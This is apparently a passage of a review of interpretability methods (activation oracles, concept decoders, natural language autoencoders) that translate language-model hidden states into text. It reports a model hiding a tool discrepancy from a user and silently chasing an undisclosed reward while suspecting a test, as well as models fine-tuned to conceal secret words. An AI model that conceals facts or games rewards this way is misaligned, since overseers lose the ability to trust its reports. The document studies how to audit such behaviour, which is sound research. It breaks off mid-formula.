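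- Predicting up to 20 tokens that came just before or just after the states in the original text.

The prediction task needs no human labels, because the answers come from the text itself. But it also trains the oracle to recover nearby text, which may not be what its users want to know. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that oracles often paraphrase this text, give vague answers, or invent details when pressed for specifics.

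But the oracles can also recover information that isn't in the prompt. In one test, researchers had trained 20 versions of the open model Gemma-2-9B to give hints about a secret word without writing it. Each version had a different word, which didn't appear in the prompt. An oracle that had never received hidden states from any specially trained model named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. This is good evidence that the oracle's answers depend on the hidden states.

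#### The 2026 revision

Bauer and colleagues replaced the questions about hidden instructions with questions about the target model's own chain of thought. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cuts the chain of thought in two and writes a question about the second part, such as whether the model is about to abandon its current approach. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the hidden states there. The right answer now comes from what the target went on to write, which is better than taking it from the prompt. But we still have only Sonnet's judgment that the hidden states contain the answer.

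They also trained the oracle on more text that the target had written, gave it states from five neighbouring layers at once, and doubled the strength of the injection. On their own tests, where 0 means chance, the score rose from 0.244 to 0.435. The new questions alone raised the score to 0.310.

Bauer and colleagues describe the gains in capability as marginal, though they found the new oracle less vague and easier to use. It still often makes things up. One remedy is to ask the same question ten times and keep an answer only if at least eight responses agree on it. In the secret-word test, this kept 19.4% of the cases, and 94.3% of those answers were right, compared with 46.6% without the filter. Repetition can only remove errors that vary between responses, so it would not have helped with Qwen's tendency to guess "apple" whatever concept researchers had injected.

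### Passing the state through a list of concepts

An oracle's user can't easily tell which part of a hidden state led to an answer. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, make this easier by restricting what the verbalizer receives. Their encoder has a dictionary of 32,768 directions, which they call concepts. It calculates how strongly each one is present in a state, keeps the 16 strongest, and discards the rest:

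a′ = W₂ · Top16(W₁a + b)

Here a is the state, W₁ and b measure the concepts, and W₂ turns the 16 remaining concepts back into a vector. The decoder, a copy of the target model with a small trained addition, receives only a′ and a question. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't select concepts to suit a particular answer.

Training has two stages. In the first, the target reads 32 tokens of web text, the encoder compresses the states from the last 16, and the decoder predicts the next 16 tokens. In the second, the encoder stays fixed while the decoder learns to answer questions about what the target assumes about a user, such as whether they are married. The second stage uses only dialogues in which the target's answers to several questions fit the same assumption, so its labels depend on how the target behaves, unlike the labels for the pirate instruction.

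A separate automated process labels each concept based on the texts that activate it most. People can then compare the decoder's answers with the active concepts. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused harmful requests, it usually gave the user's safety as the reason. When the decoder was asked whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, it mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label about legal contexts and responsibility.

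This supports the claim that the states contain something about the law. But a request for bomb-making instructions might activate legal concepts even if liability had no effect on the refusal. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to test why a model refused.

The evidence is better for a mistake in arithmetic. The same model often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked what else the model was considering, the decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30% of cases, and concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90%. Earlier researchers had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the error. That intervention is evidence that dates contribute to the mistake, whereas the active concepts alone would show only that dates were present.

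The bottleneck can make the decoder perform worse. In one test of whether the decoder could recognise a disguised harmful request, removing the bottleneck more than tripled its success rate, even though the decoder had never trained without one.

### Natural language autoencoders

All these trained verbalizers learn from answers that researchers can get elsewhere, such as from the prompt or the text that follows. But nobody has a correct description of everything in a hidden state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid needing one by having a second network try to rebuild the state from the generated description.

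A natural language autoencoder involves three copies of a model:

- The target model, which stays fixed and supplies a hidden state h, usually from about two thirds of the way through its layers.
- The verbalizer, a full copy. Its prompt asks for four or five short passages describing a vector, and h takes the place of one token in that prompt.
- The reconstructor, a copy that keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads the description, and a learned formula (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) turns its hidden state at the last token into the rebuilt state ĥ.

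The researchers scale every state to length 1 before comparing them. Training then minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖²

over many hidden states and many descriptions of each. The reconstructor never receives the original text or the original state, so everything it learns about h has to come through the description.

#### Why the two halves train differently

The reconstructor outputs a list of numbers, so the training algorithm can calculate how a tiny change to each of its parameters would move that list toward h, and adjust the parameters accordingly. This is ordinary regression, with the description as the input and h as the target.

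The verbalizer outputs words, and no word is halfway between "rabbit" and "mouse". A tiny change to its parameters changes only how likely each description is, so training can't pass the error back through the text in the same way. There is also no correct description to train it on, so it needs reinforcement learning, in which a model generates several outputs and training makes the better ones more likely.

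Suppose the verbalizer writes four descriptions of one state, and the reconstructor's squared errors are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. Because the average error is 0.5, training makes the first two descriptions more likely and the last one less likely, and leaves the third about as likely as before. Training updates the verbalizer and the reconstructor at the same time, so the reconstructor gets better at using the descriptions while the verbalizer learns to write more useful ones. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses this method on the open model Qwen3-8B, with eight descriptions per state and 500 rounds of reinforcement learning.

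#### The warm start

An exact copy of the target model outputs nonsense when a hidden state from a middle layer replaces one of its input words, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin with supervised training. They cut off passages at random points, record the target's hidden state at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarize each passage. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the hidden state, and the reconstructor learns to produce the hidden state from the summary.

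Claude is instructed to identify the four or five features a language model would use to predict the next words of a passage, and to describe what the model must be "thinking about" at that point. For a passage about Korean history that breaks off partway through the word "Joseon", Claude wrote that the name needed completing, that the style was that of a formal chronicle, and that quoted dialogue probably came next.

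Claude wrote its summaries from the text alone, so they are educated guesses about what a model might represent, not observations of what the target model did represent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The verbalizer's later descriptions still consist of short paragraphs with topic headings, as the summaries did. So when a description mentions what the model expects next, the verbalizer learned to make that kind of claim from Claude's summaries, whatever the model's internal state contains.

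After the warm start, the rebuilt states explain about 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance, and reinforcement learning raises this to between 0.6 and 0.8. Each doubling of the number of training steps adds roughly the same amount, so later gains take more training. For Gemma-3-27B, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Developers may not have to repeat this for every version of a model, since *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an autoencoder loses little accuracy on lightly retrained versions of the model it was trained on.

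#### The penalty for unusual text

If reconstruction were the only reward, the verbalizer could invent a private code. In some early runs without the warm start, the text turned into gibberish while the reconstruction score kept rising. To discourage this, the training includes a penalty, called a Kullback–Leibler penalty, for moving too far from the warm-started verbalizer. Šekrst and Geld explain that it compares the probabilities the verbalizer now gives to each next token with those it gave after the warm start. In its usual form, the quantity to maximise is the average of

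−‖h − ĥ‖² − β log(p_now / p_start)

where p_now and p_start are the probabilities of the description under the current and the warm-started verbalizer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A code like "3-1" might identify a state perfectly, but the warm-started verbalizer would almost never write it, so p_start would be tiny and the penalty large. Ordinary English about the same state costs much less.

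The penalty seems to work. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowers the reconstruction score only slightly, so the reconstructor mostly uses their ordinary meaning rather than odd wording.

#### Nothing in the training demands truth

The warm start favors text that resembles Claude's summaries, and the penalty keeps the text close to that style. The reconstruction score rewards text that is specific enough to identify the state. A false sentence can meet all three criteria. Text is grounded when it depends on the state and is true of it. Training encourages the dependence, because a description that didn't depend on the state would be useless for rebuilding it, but it doesn't directly reward truth.

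Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, defines a good explanation as one that leads to an accurate reconstruction. This is a reasonable training target when nobody knows the right answer, but most people mean something different by a good explanation. In one of the summary's examples of this difference, the verbalizer described a state from a poem about a carrot and quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt.

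#### Chalnev's version

Chalnev independently developed the same idea in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*. The verbalizer reads states from the middle layer of Qwen3-8B. Its initial training uses Pan and colleagues' questions and the prediction of nearby tokens instead of summaries. Reinforcement learning then rewards accurate reconstruction of those states, again with a penalty for drifting into strange text.

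Chalnev is more pessimistic and describes the output as mostly guesses about the surrounding text. For a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, the verbalizer's description was about Sarah giving away marbles. Yet the descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right state from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev takes this as a sign that the round trip from state to text and back works, not that the descriptions are good.

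Descriptions can also leave out important facts. Chalnev gave the target model multiplication problems with two-digit answers and recorded its state just before it answered. A linear probe could read the first digit of the answer from that state every time, but none of 50 descriptions gave the correct answer. Either the verbalizer had failed to find the digit, or it had learned that mentioning it barely improved reconstruction.

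Some of the contrast with Anthropic's results may come from the warm start. Chalnev suspects that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the verbalizer did at first. A verbalizer that starts by guessing the surrounding text would get better at guessing it, because the reconstructor learns to rely on those guesses.

### Three case studies

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their autoencoder on Claude Opus 4.6 and checked their findings with other methods. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes that recur across several tokens, because individual details are often wrong.

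#### A planned rhyme

The first line of the couplet about the carrot ends with "grab it", and Opus 4.6 wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" as the second. The description of the model's state at the line break already mentioned a rabbit many times. This suggests that the model had planned the rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues had earlier found the same kind of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

To test this, the researchers made the edit from "rabbit" to "mouse" described earlier, and also changed "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then pushed the model's real state at the line break along Δ, the difference between the two rebuilt states:

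new state = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the size of the push relative to the state. Taking the difference between the two rebuilt states largely cancels out the mistakes they share. Once α reached 0.5, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the push worked only about half the time, and some lines were garbled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

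The researchers also tried *replacing* the state at the line break with the one rebuilt from the edited description. In Opus 4.6, this didn't change the model's behaviour. The plan to write "rabbit" may be spread over several tokens or matter more at another layer, or the rebuilt state may be too inaccurate. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" when the researchers applied the autoencoder to the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning. So the evidence that the described state controls the rhyme is much stronger for Haiku than for Opus.

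#### A rigged tool

In the second case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve a simple arithmetic problem by running code. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy.

According to the descriptions, the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool and went back to that answer afterward. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model was still reading the problem. When the model wrote its answer, it drew on the tool's output, but more strongly on its earlier result.

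The graph is good evidence for the claim about the early calculation because it comes from a method that doesn't use the descriptions. But it doesn't cover the descriptions' mentions of deception, which appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer. From this timing, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues infer that the model was registering the mismatch and had not planned to deceive anyone. That is plausible, but a verbalizer might well write about deception whenever a reported number conflicts with a tool's output.

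#### From "reward" to "penalty"

In the last case, the system prompt included a formula that gave a reward of 0.2 for even numbers and nothing for odd ones. The user asked for a random *odd* number between 0 and 100. Without the formula, Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number. With it, the model almost always gave an even one, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward. The descriptions of its activations included the reward, along with a suspicion that the situation was a test.

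The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in five descriptions of the model's state at the formula's final character. They rebuilt a state from each original and each edited description, averaged the five differences, and added the result to the model's state at that character. Odd answers became much more common, and they increased more than after adding a change in a random direction. Every answer was still a number.

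This is a better test than the rhyme experiment, where the edited description contained the word "mouse" and the push might simply have made the model more likely to write that word. Here the edit didn't mention odd numbers as the answer to give, so the model had to get from a penalty on even numbers to an odd answer.

However, whether Opus 4.6 answered with even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, including the size of the reward. The researchers could not reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

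### What does editing a description and steering establish?

Both steering experiments show that the reconstructor has learned a useful connection between words and directions in the target's hidden states. Changing a word produces a direction, and pushing the target along that direction changes its output roughly as the new word suggests. This would be unlikely if the verbalizer and the reconstructor were communicating in a private code.

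Steering experiments provide less support for the original description. Someone could add "even numbers are penalised" to the description of an unrelated state, reconstruct activations from both versions, and perhaps get a direction that also makes odd answers more likely. The experiment would then work even if nothing in the verbalizer's description of that state was true. Steering tests how adding the edit's effect changes the model's behavior, while the original description is a claim about what the state already contained. Replacing or removing the described content tests that claim more directly, so the different results for Haiku and Opus matter.

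Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description of the reward captured the model's latent belief about its situation, which then influenced its choice of number. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, in which the altered state does affect the choice but could be a belief, a record of the instructions, or a tendency toward certain outputs. Pushing any of these in the same direction could produce more odd numbers. The researchers built the push from the edited wording, so it might affect the model in the same way as a line in the prompt announcing a penalty for even numbers.

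The weaker reading fits the evidence better because the experiment doesn't separate these possibilities. A follow-up could separate them by keeping the reward formula in the prompt and adding that it no longer applies. A record of the formula would probably remain after this addition, while a belief that even numbers earn a reward should weaken. If the descriptions at later tokens still included a reward for even numbers, but the model went back to giving odd ones, it would be wrong to call what the verbalizer found a belief.

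## Do the translations say more than the input text does?

Hidden states preserve much of the text that produced them, which is one reason a belief is hard to tell apart from a record of the prompt. For the same reason, a verbalizer can recover a country's name from the hidden states and supply the currency from its own training. Its answer then reveals nothing about the target model that the prompt didn't.

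*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many of the oracles' apparent successes to "text inversion", in which an oracle recovers the input text and answers from it.

### Answering without the hidden states

Li and colleagues tested this on six kinds of facts, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. They used two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B, each as both target and verbalizer. The trained verbalizer, which had learned from Pan and colleagues' questions about hidden instructions, received the states of every input token. Patchscopes, which needs no training, received only the last token's state. The figures below are average shares of correct answers.

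| Basis for the answer | Llama | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, trained verbalizer | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| One hidden state, Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| The input text | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Text rebuilt from the hidden states | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Neither method beat a model that only read the text, so these questions can't show that a verbalizer has privileged information. On Llama, though, the trained verbalizer did somewhat better on athletes' sports (0.84 versus 0.76) and playing positions (0.66 versus 0.59). But an answer counted only if it appeared within 20 tokens, which penalised the text-only model for being wordier. The Patchscopes scores are also unstable, since running the same test in a different order on the processors raised Llama's average from 0.38 to 0.49.

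### Turning hidden states back into text

The table's last row comes from an experiment on whether text inversion is possible. Li and colleagues trained a copy of each model to reproduce the original text from its layer 15 states, using 8.8 million passages of other text. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures shared word sequences. With the states of every token, the rebuilt text scored about 95 out of 100. With one token's state, it scored 13 at best. For example, "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005", which keeps the phrase's structure but gets the stadium's name wrong.

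An ordinary copy of the model then answered the questions using the text rebuilt from all the states. It did as well as it had with the original text, and at least as well as the verbalizer. So a verbalizer that receives every token's state has access to nearly the whole prompt. A natural language autoencoder normally receives one state at a time, which makes it much harder to recover the text verbatim, but it can still pick up the topic and the last few words.

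### When the two models know different facts

Li and colleagues also made up people whose details the target knew and the verbalizer didn't. They gave each of 72 people a country and five favourites, such as a food and a sport, and trained the target on biographies and interviews. The target then processed only "My name is" followed by a name. There were three versions of the data:

- **Plausible:** the details suit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket.
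- **Shuffled:** the details are mixed up, so Mohammad Aziz comes from France and likes skiing.
- **Fantasy:** everything is invented, so Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and likes Zephyrball.

With Llama, the trained verbalizer named the right country 72% of the time in the plausible version, 3% in the shuffled version and never in the fantasy version. In the shuffled version, 94% of its answers matched the country from the plausible version. It evidently gave the country that each name suggested, regardless of what the target had learned.

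The zero in the fantasy version is harder to interpret because the target may not have retrieved the invented facts while processing a bare introduction, even though it could recall most of them when asked directly. Words like "Veloria" were also new to the verbalizer. After Li and colleagues trained it on other people from a larger fantasy world, it correctly answered 15% to 33% of questions about people left out of its training, depending on the attribute. A linear probe scored 18% to 38%. Each attribute had ten or fewer possible answers, so guessing would have scored about 10%, and neither method did much better.

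Their last test reversed the setup, so that the verbalizer had learned about the fantasy world and the target had not. A verbalizer that reported only what the target had learned would score zero. The trained verbalizer scored 12% to 45% and Patchscopes 24% to 50%. Some correct answers may have been lucky guesses, but they must all have come from the verbalizer, because the target had never learned these invented facts.

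Leading questions can also override the hidden states. In one case, the target model had processed a phrase about a New Zealand coin. When the question included a claim that the currency must be the shekel, the trained verbalizer answered that it was "indeed the Shekel".

These results are convincing for the two methods Li and colleagues tested, on models with about eight billion parameters, but they may not apply to later verbalizers. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles, which they trained on more varied tasks, can recover biographical facts that a model learned in fine-tuning and that don't appear in its input.

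### The same text with different hidden states

Denamganaï points out that someone reading hidden states can outperform someone reading the transcript only when the transcript doesn't settle the claim in question. Models with a secret word are useful for this comparison because the word never appears in the prompt.

Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) ran an especially clean version of this test in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They used four open models, each with three fine-tuned versions that concealed different words: "moon", "ship" and "snow". All three versions of a model received the same prompts, and the verbalizers had been trained only on the original models. Where the text was identical, the descriptions named the version's own secret word at 12% to 25% of token positions and another version's word at no more than 2.8%.

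Text inversion would produce the same descriptions for all three versions, so this difference must come from the hidden states. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* also reports that, before a model writes anything, an autoencoder can reveal what the model was fine-tuned to do. The most informative tokens came before the user's prompt, where there is very little text to invert. But training a model to keep one secret probably leaves an unusually strong trace in its hidden states, and knowledge from ordinary training may be harder to find.

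Bauer and colleagues apply a similar control to activation oracles. They give the oracle states from identical tokens that followed different earlier text, and check whether its answers differ meaningfully. Their new training recipe considerably improved the results. They also asked the oracle why a model was about to abandon its line of reasoning. The original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when given only the last token's state and 2.10 when given the last 50 tokens' states. The second score was higher than Qwen3-8B's when given the whole text.

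That comparison favours the oracle, because the oracle was trained for this kind of question and the text reader wasn't. Bauer and colleagues also trained a text-only model on the same task, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They consider this weak evidence because they ran the experiment early and only once, but it is a good control that few studies include. They also found that oracles trained on narrow tasks could match linear probes but never significantly beat them.

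### What Qwen can't report from the text

The strongest evidence from ordinary documents comes from Bazzani and Mossing's November 2026 study, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They looked for facts that would help a model predict text but that it has probably never learned to state:

- The age group of a blog's author (three groups).
- The period in which a book was written, between 1700 and 1920 (three periods).
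- The native language of someone writing an essay in English (nine languages).

The experiment excluded documents that revealed the answer. Qwen3-8B then guessed each fact from either the document or an autoencoder's descriptions of Qwen's hidden states at four to eight random positions. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions than with the document for almost all of the 32 wordings of the request.

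If the descriptions were only imperfect copies of the document, Qwen should have done better with the document. It didn't, so the descriptions contain something Qwen doesn't get from reading the text. It's less clear that the target had already inferred it. The verbalizer is a trained copy of Qwen, and it could have recovered part of the text and inferred something about the writer from an unusual phrase. Its initial training used summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which may have taught it to comment on such things. The right comparison would be a copy of Qwen trained to write the same kind of description from the text, much like Bauer and colleagues' text-only model.

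The advantage also depends on which model reads the text. Given only the text, Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen, so for these three facts, an auditor with access to a stronger model could just give it the document. The descriptions would be more useful if the strongest available model also encoded information that it couldn't report.

#### Hints and made-up results

Two of Bazzani and Mossing's tests are closer to what an auditor would want to know. One was whether a judge could tell if a hint had caused a mistake. Qwen answered 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside the correct option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. Sometimes the misplaced square caused Qwen's wrong answer, and sometimes Qwen gave the same wrong answer without the square. The judge tried to distinguish these cases using a description of the state at the last square. Neither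 longer training nor any change to the autoencoder improved the results much. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the states may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

In the other test, Qwen had to do clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken. The test examined cases in which Qwen invented a result without saying so. Some descriptions of these cases mentioned things like "mock license records", while only about 1% of descriptions of honest transcripts suggested that Qwen had made something up. This is promising, but results varied a lot between training runs, and someone who read the whole transcript might also have noticed that the tool had failed.

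#### More layers and fewer false claims

Bazzani and Mossing also tested 20 versions of Qwen with secret words. The autoencoder described Qwen's state at the token that opens its reply, and Opus 4.8 made three guesses at the word from that description. For six of the words, including "snow" and "smile", the autoencoder revealed the word more reliably when given a state from an early layer than one from layer 24, the layer it was trained on.

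They therefore trained a version whose verbalizer receives the states from layers 8 to 35 together, while its reconstructor still rebuilds only layer 24. This version found those six words more often and did about as well as the original or better on the other tests. Adding a weighted combination of the states from earlier tokens improved guesses about a book's period but made little difference elsewhere.

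Averaging states over a stretch of text reduces the work of reading long transcripts, but it helps with only some questions. The secret word was easiest to find at the start of the reply, so averaging over more text made it harder to find. Signs of an invented result ran through the whole invented passage, so averaging made them easier to find until the stretch became longer than the passage.

To reduce false claims, the researchers added 50 training steps after the usual 500. During these steps, Opus 4.8 compared each description with the preceding text and several continuations Qwen might write, then rewarded specific, correct claims and penalised false ones. The descriptions became substantially more accurate about the text but mentioned artificially injected concepts less often.

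Using this reward throughout training made the descriptions vague. For an announcement that mentioned Cornell gift cards, the original autoencoder wrongly named UC Berkeley and Loyola, while the version trained with the reward throughout wrote only that the setting was "likely university". The reward also isn't affected by any claim that the judge can't check, including claims about the model's inner state. It therefore makes descriptions of the document more accurate but doesn't directly improve their accuracy about the model's computation.

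#### Better reconstruction can mean less useful text

Every test score rose sharply over the first 100 steps of training. Secret words and injected concepts then became easier to find for most of the remaining training, while scores for hints and authors' ages stayed roughly flat. Two scores fell even though reconstruction kept improving. One was for a book's period, and the other was for naming a plausible method, such as Vieta's formula, behind an answer Qwen gave to a mathematics problem without writing any steps. The scores are averages over 12 training runs, so these patterns probably aren't specific to one autoencoder.

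Bazzani and Mossing's explanation is that training can reward text inversion, because a description can help rebuild a state by repeating the text that produced it. Information that contributes less to reconstruction then drops out, even if an auditor would value it more.

In another version of their autoencoder, the verbalizer received the states of 12 consecutive tokens, and its descriptions quoted 11.2 consecutive tokens of the document on average, compared with 2.8 for the original. The researchers then trained a reconstructor on the last 12 tokens of the text instead of a description. It explained 0.64 of the variance, compared with about 0.8 for the full autoencoder. A short quotation can therefore account for most of a high reconstruction score. However, the extra quoting didn't noticeably hurt this version on most of their other tests.

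### Missing a word that is there

Verbalizers can also leave out information that a probe finds, as Chalnev's did with the first digit of a product. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to each keep one of five words secret ("leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book"), then trained an activation oracle on the hidden states of each copy. The figures below are for models that gave hints about their word and had no other fine-tuning data.

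| Oracle's training | Named the secret word |
|---|---|
| Original Qwen | 94% |
| A model with a different secret word | 71% |
| A model with the same secret word | 35% |

Each oracle's blind spot was for its own word. The researchers also made models that kept both "leaf" and "moon" secret. On these models, the "leaf" oracle gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the "moon" oracle did the reverse.

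Information about the secret word still reached the "leaf" oracle. When the oracle processed states from a model giving hints, a linear probe on its late-layer states identified the word about 93% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five. But when the researchers used the oracle's output stage to rank every possible next token from those states, "leaf" typically came 8,788th. It came third in the oracle trained on the original Qwen. Removing the changes training had made to layers 18 to 23 of the "leaf" oracle did the most to restore the word's probability.

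The oracle probably learned to disregard the trace of the word because the trace was in every training example and never helped answer a question. Bersia and Gaintseva have not identified the mechanism, and they studied only one model and five words. Their probes may also be less informative than they seem, because states from the same fine-tuned models appeared in both the training and test examples. A probe could have learned to recognise the model instead of the word. The 94% for the oracle trained on the original Qwen is better evidence that the word was readable, because that oracle had to produce the word itself.

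Training on fine-tuned models doesn't always have this effect. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that reinforcement learning on the *differences* between fine-tuned and original models made an autoencoder better at recovering secret words from models it hadn't trained on. Subtracting the original model's state leaves mostly what fine-tuning changed, so an autoencoder that ignored the trace of the secret word would have trouble rebuilding the difference. Someone auditing a suspicious model should at least try a verbalizer that wasn't trained on that model before concluding that nothing is hidden in it.

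Even a verbalizer without a blind spot mentions a secret only occasionally. In Torrielli and colleagues' tests, the secret word appeared in the descriptions at 14% to 27% of positions. At 14%, eight positions chosen at random would all miss the word about 30% of the time, if each has an independent chance. It helps to choose positions by their place in the conversation, such as the markers between the user's message and the reply. On three of the four datasets they tested, reading just 5% of the positions, chosen this way, kept 95.8% of the success rate from reading them all.

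## Does rebuilding an activation from its description show that the description is true?

A verbalizer can miss a secret word in its target's hidden states, and it can also write things that are false. Natural language autoencoders seem to protect against this, because each description gets a reconstruction score. It is tempting to treat a high score as confirmation of everything in the description. Šekrst and Geld argue that this is a mistake. Their argument has three steps:

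1. To rebuild a state, the reconstructor needs a description that distinguishes it from other states.
2. A description can do this even if some of its sentences are false. The true sentences may be specific enough on their own, or a false one may still point to roughly the right state.
3. A high score for the whole description therefore doesn't confirm any particular sentence in it.

Their example is a description that says a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that it "is the model deciding to soften bad news". If the two quoted words are enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the state, deleting the claim about bad news doesn't make the reconstruction any worse. Replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class doesn't either, as long as the new wording doesn't change the rebuilt state.

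One could object that such wording often moves the rebuilt state, as the change from "reward" to "penalty" did for Claude Opus 4.6. Šekrst and Geld reply that a word gets credit for where it moves the rebuilt state, whether or not the word is true. That seems right, but their argument shows only that false claims *can* survive training. Training might still remove most false claims if they usually made reconstruction worse.

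### How many of the claims are false?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran Opus 4.6's autoencoder on ordinary documents and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check the claims in the resulting descriptions against the text. More specific claims were correct less often. Zhang and Turner (2026) report in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?* that 64% of claims about themes were correct, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer got the subject right but named a source that the text didn't mention.

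Claims that appeared at several of a text's last ten tokens were more likely to be true than claims that appeared at only one, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust recurring themes more than single details. Repetition is only a rough guide to truth, because neighbouring hidden states are similar and could lead a verbalizer to repeat the same mistake.

The autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models do worse. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, had a language model compare each claim in the descriptions with the source text. To test whether the descriptions were informative, they also had a model choose the text's real continuation from ten options using only the description.

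| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Correct continuation chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 99.0% |

A description can evidently be very informative even when most of its claims lack support. One source text gave a singer's stage name as Jonn Hart and his real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. A description from an autoencoder for Qwen gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but a reader could infer from them that the text is about someone's real name and that the surname probably contains a double "l".

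The figures in the middle column probably overstate how often the descriptions are wrong about the hidden state, because a correct statement about what the model expects to come next counts as unsupported if the source text doesn't imply it. But strict scoring doesn't fully explain these figures. Zhang and Turner trained their own autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B and used a judge that skipped claims it couldn't check and allowed partial credit on the rest. It still rated only 7.6% of the claims as correct.

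#### Does more training help?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during reinforcement learning. Zhang and Turner found that accuracy fell from 21% to 7.6%. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. An index combining the two correlated with the reconstruction score at 0.78 to 0.96.

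Those correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because any two quantities that rise during training will correlate. The share of unsupported claims also rose by no more than about 11 percentage points, so most of the problem existed before reinforcement learning began. The studies used different target models, data and judges, which may be why one found a flat rate and the others found a decline in accuracy. None found that better reconstruction made the claims more accurate.

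### An autoencoder trained on false descriptions

Zhang and Turner tested the second step of Šekrst and Geld's argument almost directly. For the initial training, they asked Claude for false statements related to the text instead of its best guesses about the model's thinking. They then ran the usual reinforcement learning.

| Initial descriptions | Variance explained at the end | Claims judged correct at the end |
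|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false statements | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders rebuilt hidden states almost equally well, although one made about ten times as many correct claims as the other. Reinforcement learning had raised the accuracy of the less accurate one only from 0.08% to 0.7%.

Training does remove some kinds of nonsense. In another experiment, Zhang and Turner ended every initial description with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The sentence disappeared within 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. It was the same for every state, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor tell states apart. The false statements in the main experiment could help with this because they varied with the text.

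Zhang and Turner suggest two explanations for how mostly false text can rebuild an activation so well. One is that the reconstruction relies mostly on a few true fragments. Claude almost always quoted the text's last word correctly, even when it was supposed to write only false statements. An autoencoder trained on just the final paragraph of each normal description, which covers the last token, reached 0.67.

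The other explanation is that the false claims follow a pattern. If Claude tends to invent Portuguese fishing villages for texts about Latin American textiles, the reconstructor can learn to associate those villages with such texts. Both explanations may be true, and the experiment doesn't separate them. The experiment also used only one small model, whose descriptions were much less accurate than those for Opus 4.6 even with normal training.

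### Which claims does the score depend on?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time to test whether each affected reconstruction. On average, deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Deleting a false claim related to the text harmed reconstruction more than deleting an unrelated false claim. Both patterns were noisy, and they call the reconstructor only a weak check on single claims.

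Šekrst and Geld think these results show that the score measures how close a description is to the text, not whether it is true. The invented source on Korean history, for example, would still direct the reconstructor toward Korean history. True claims would affect the score most only because they tend to be closest to the text. The deletion results can't rule out some extra benefit from truth, but closeness explains both patterns.

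Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changes claims instead of deleting them. The test starts with a score for the whole description:

r = (cos(ĥ, h) − floor) / (1 − floor)

The cosine of the rebuilt state ĥ and the original h is 1 when they point in the same direction. The floor is the average cosine between rebuilt states and the *wrong* originals, so r is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect match. Dingeto then replaces one claim with a false alternative and measures the drop:

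drop = r(original description) − r(description with one claim flipped)

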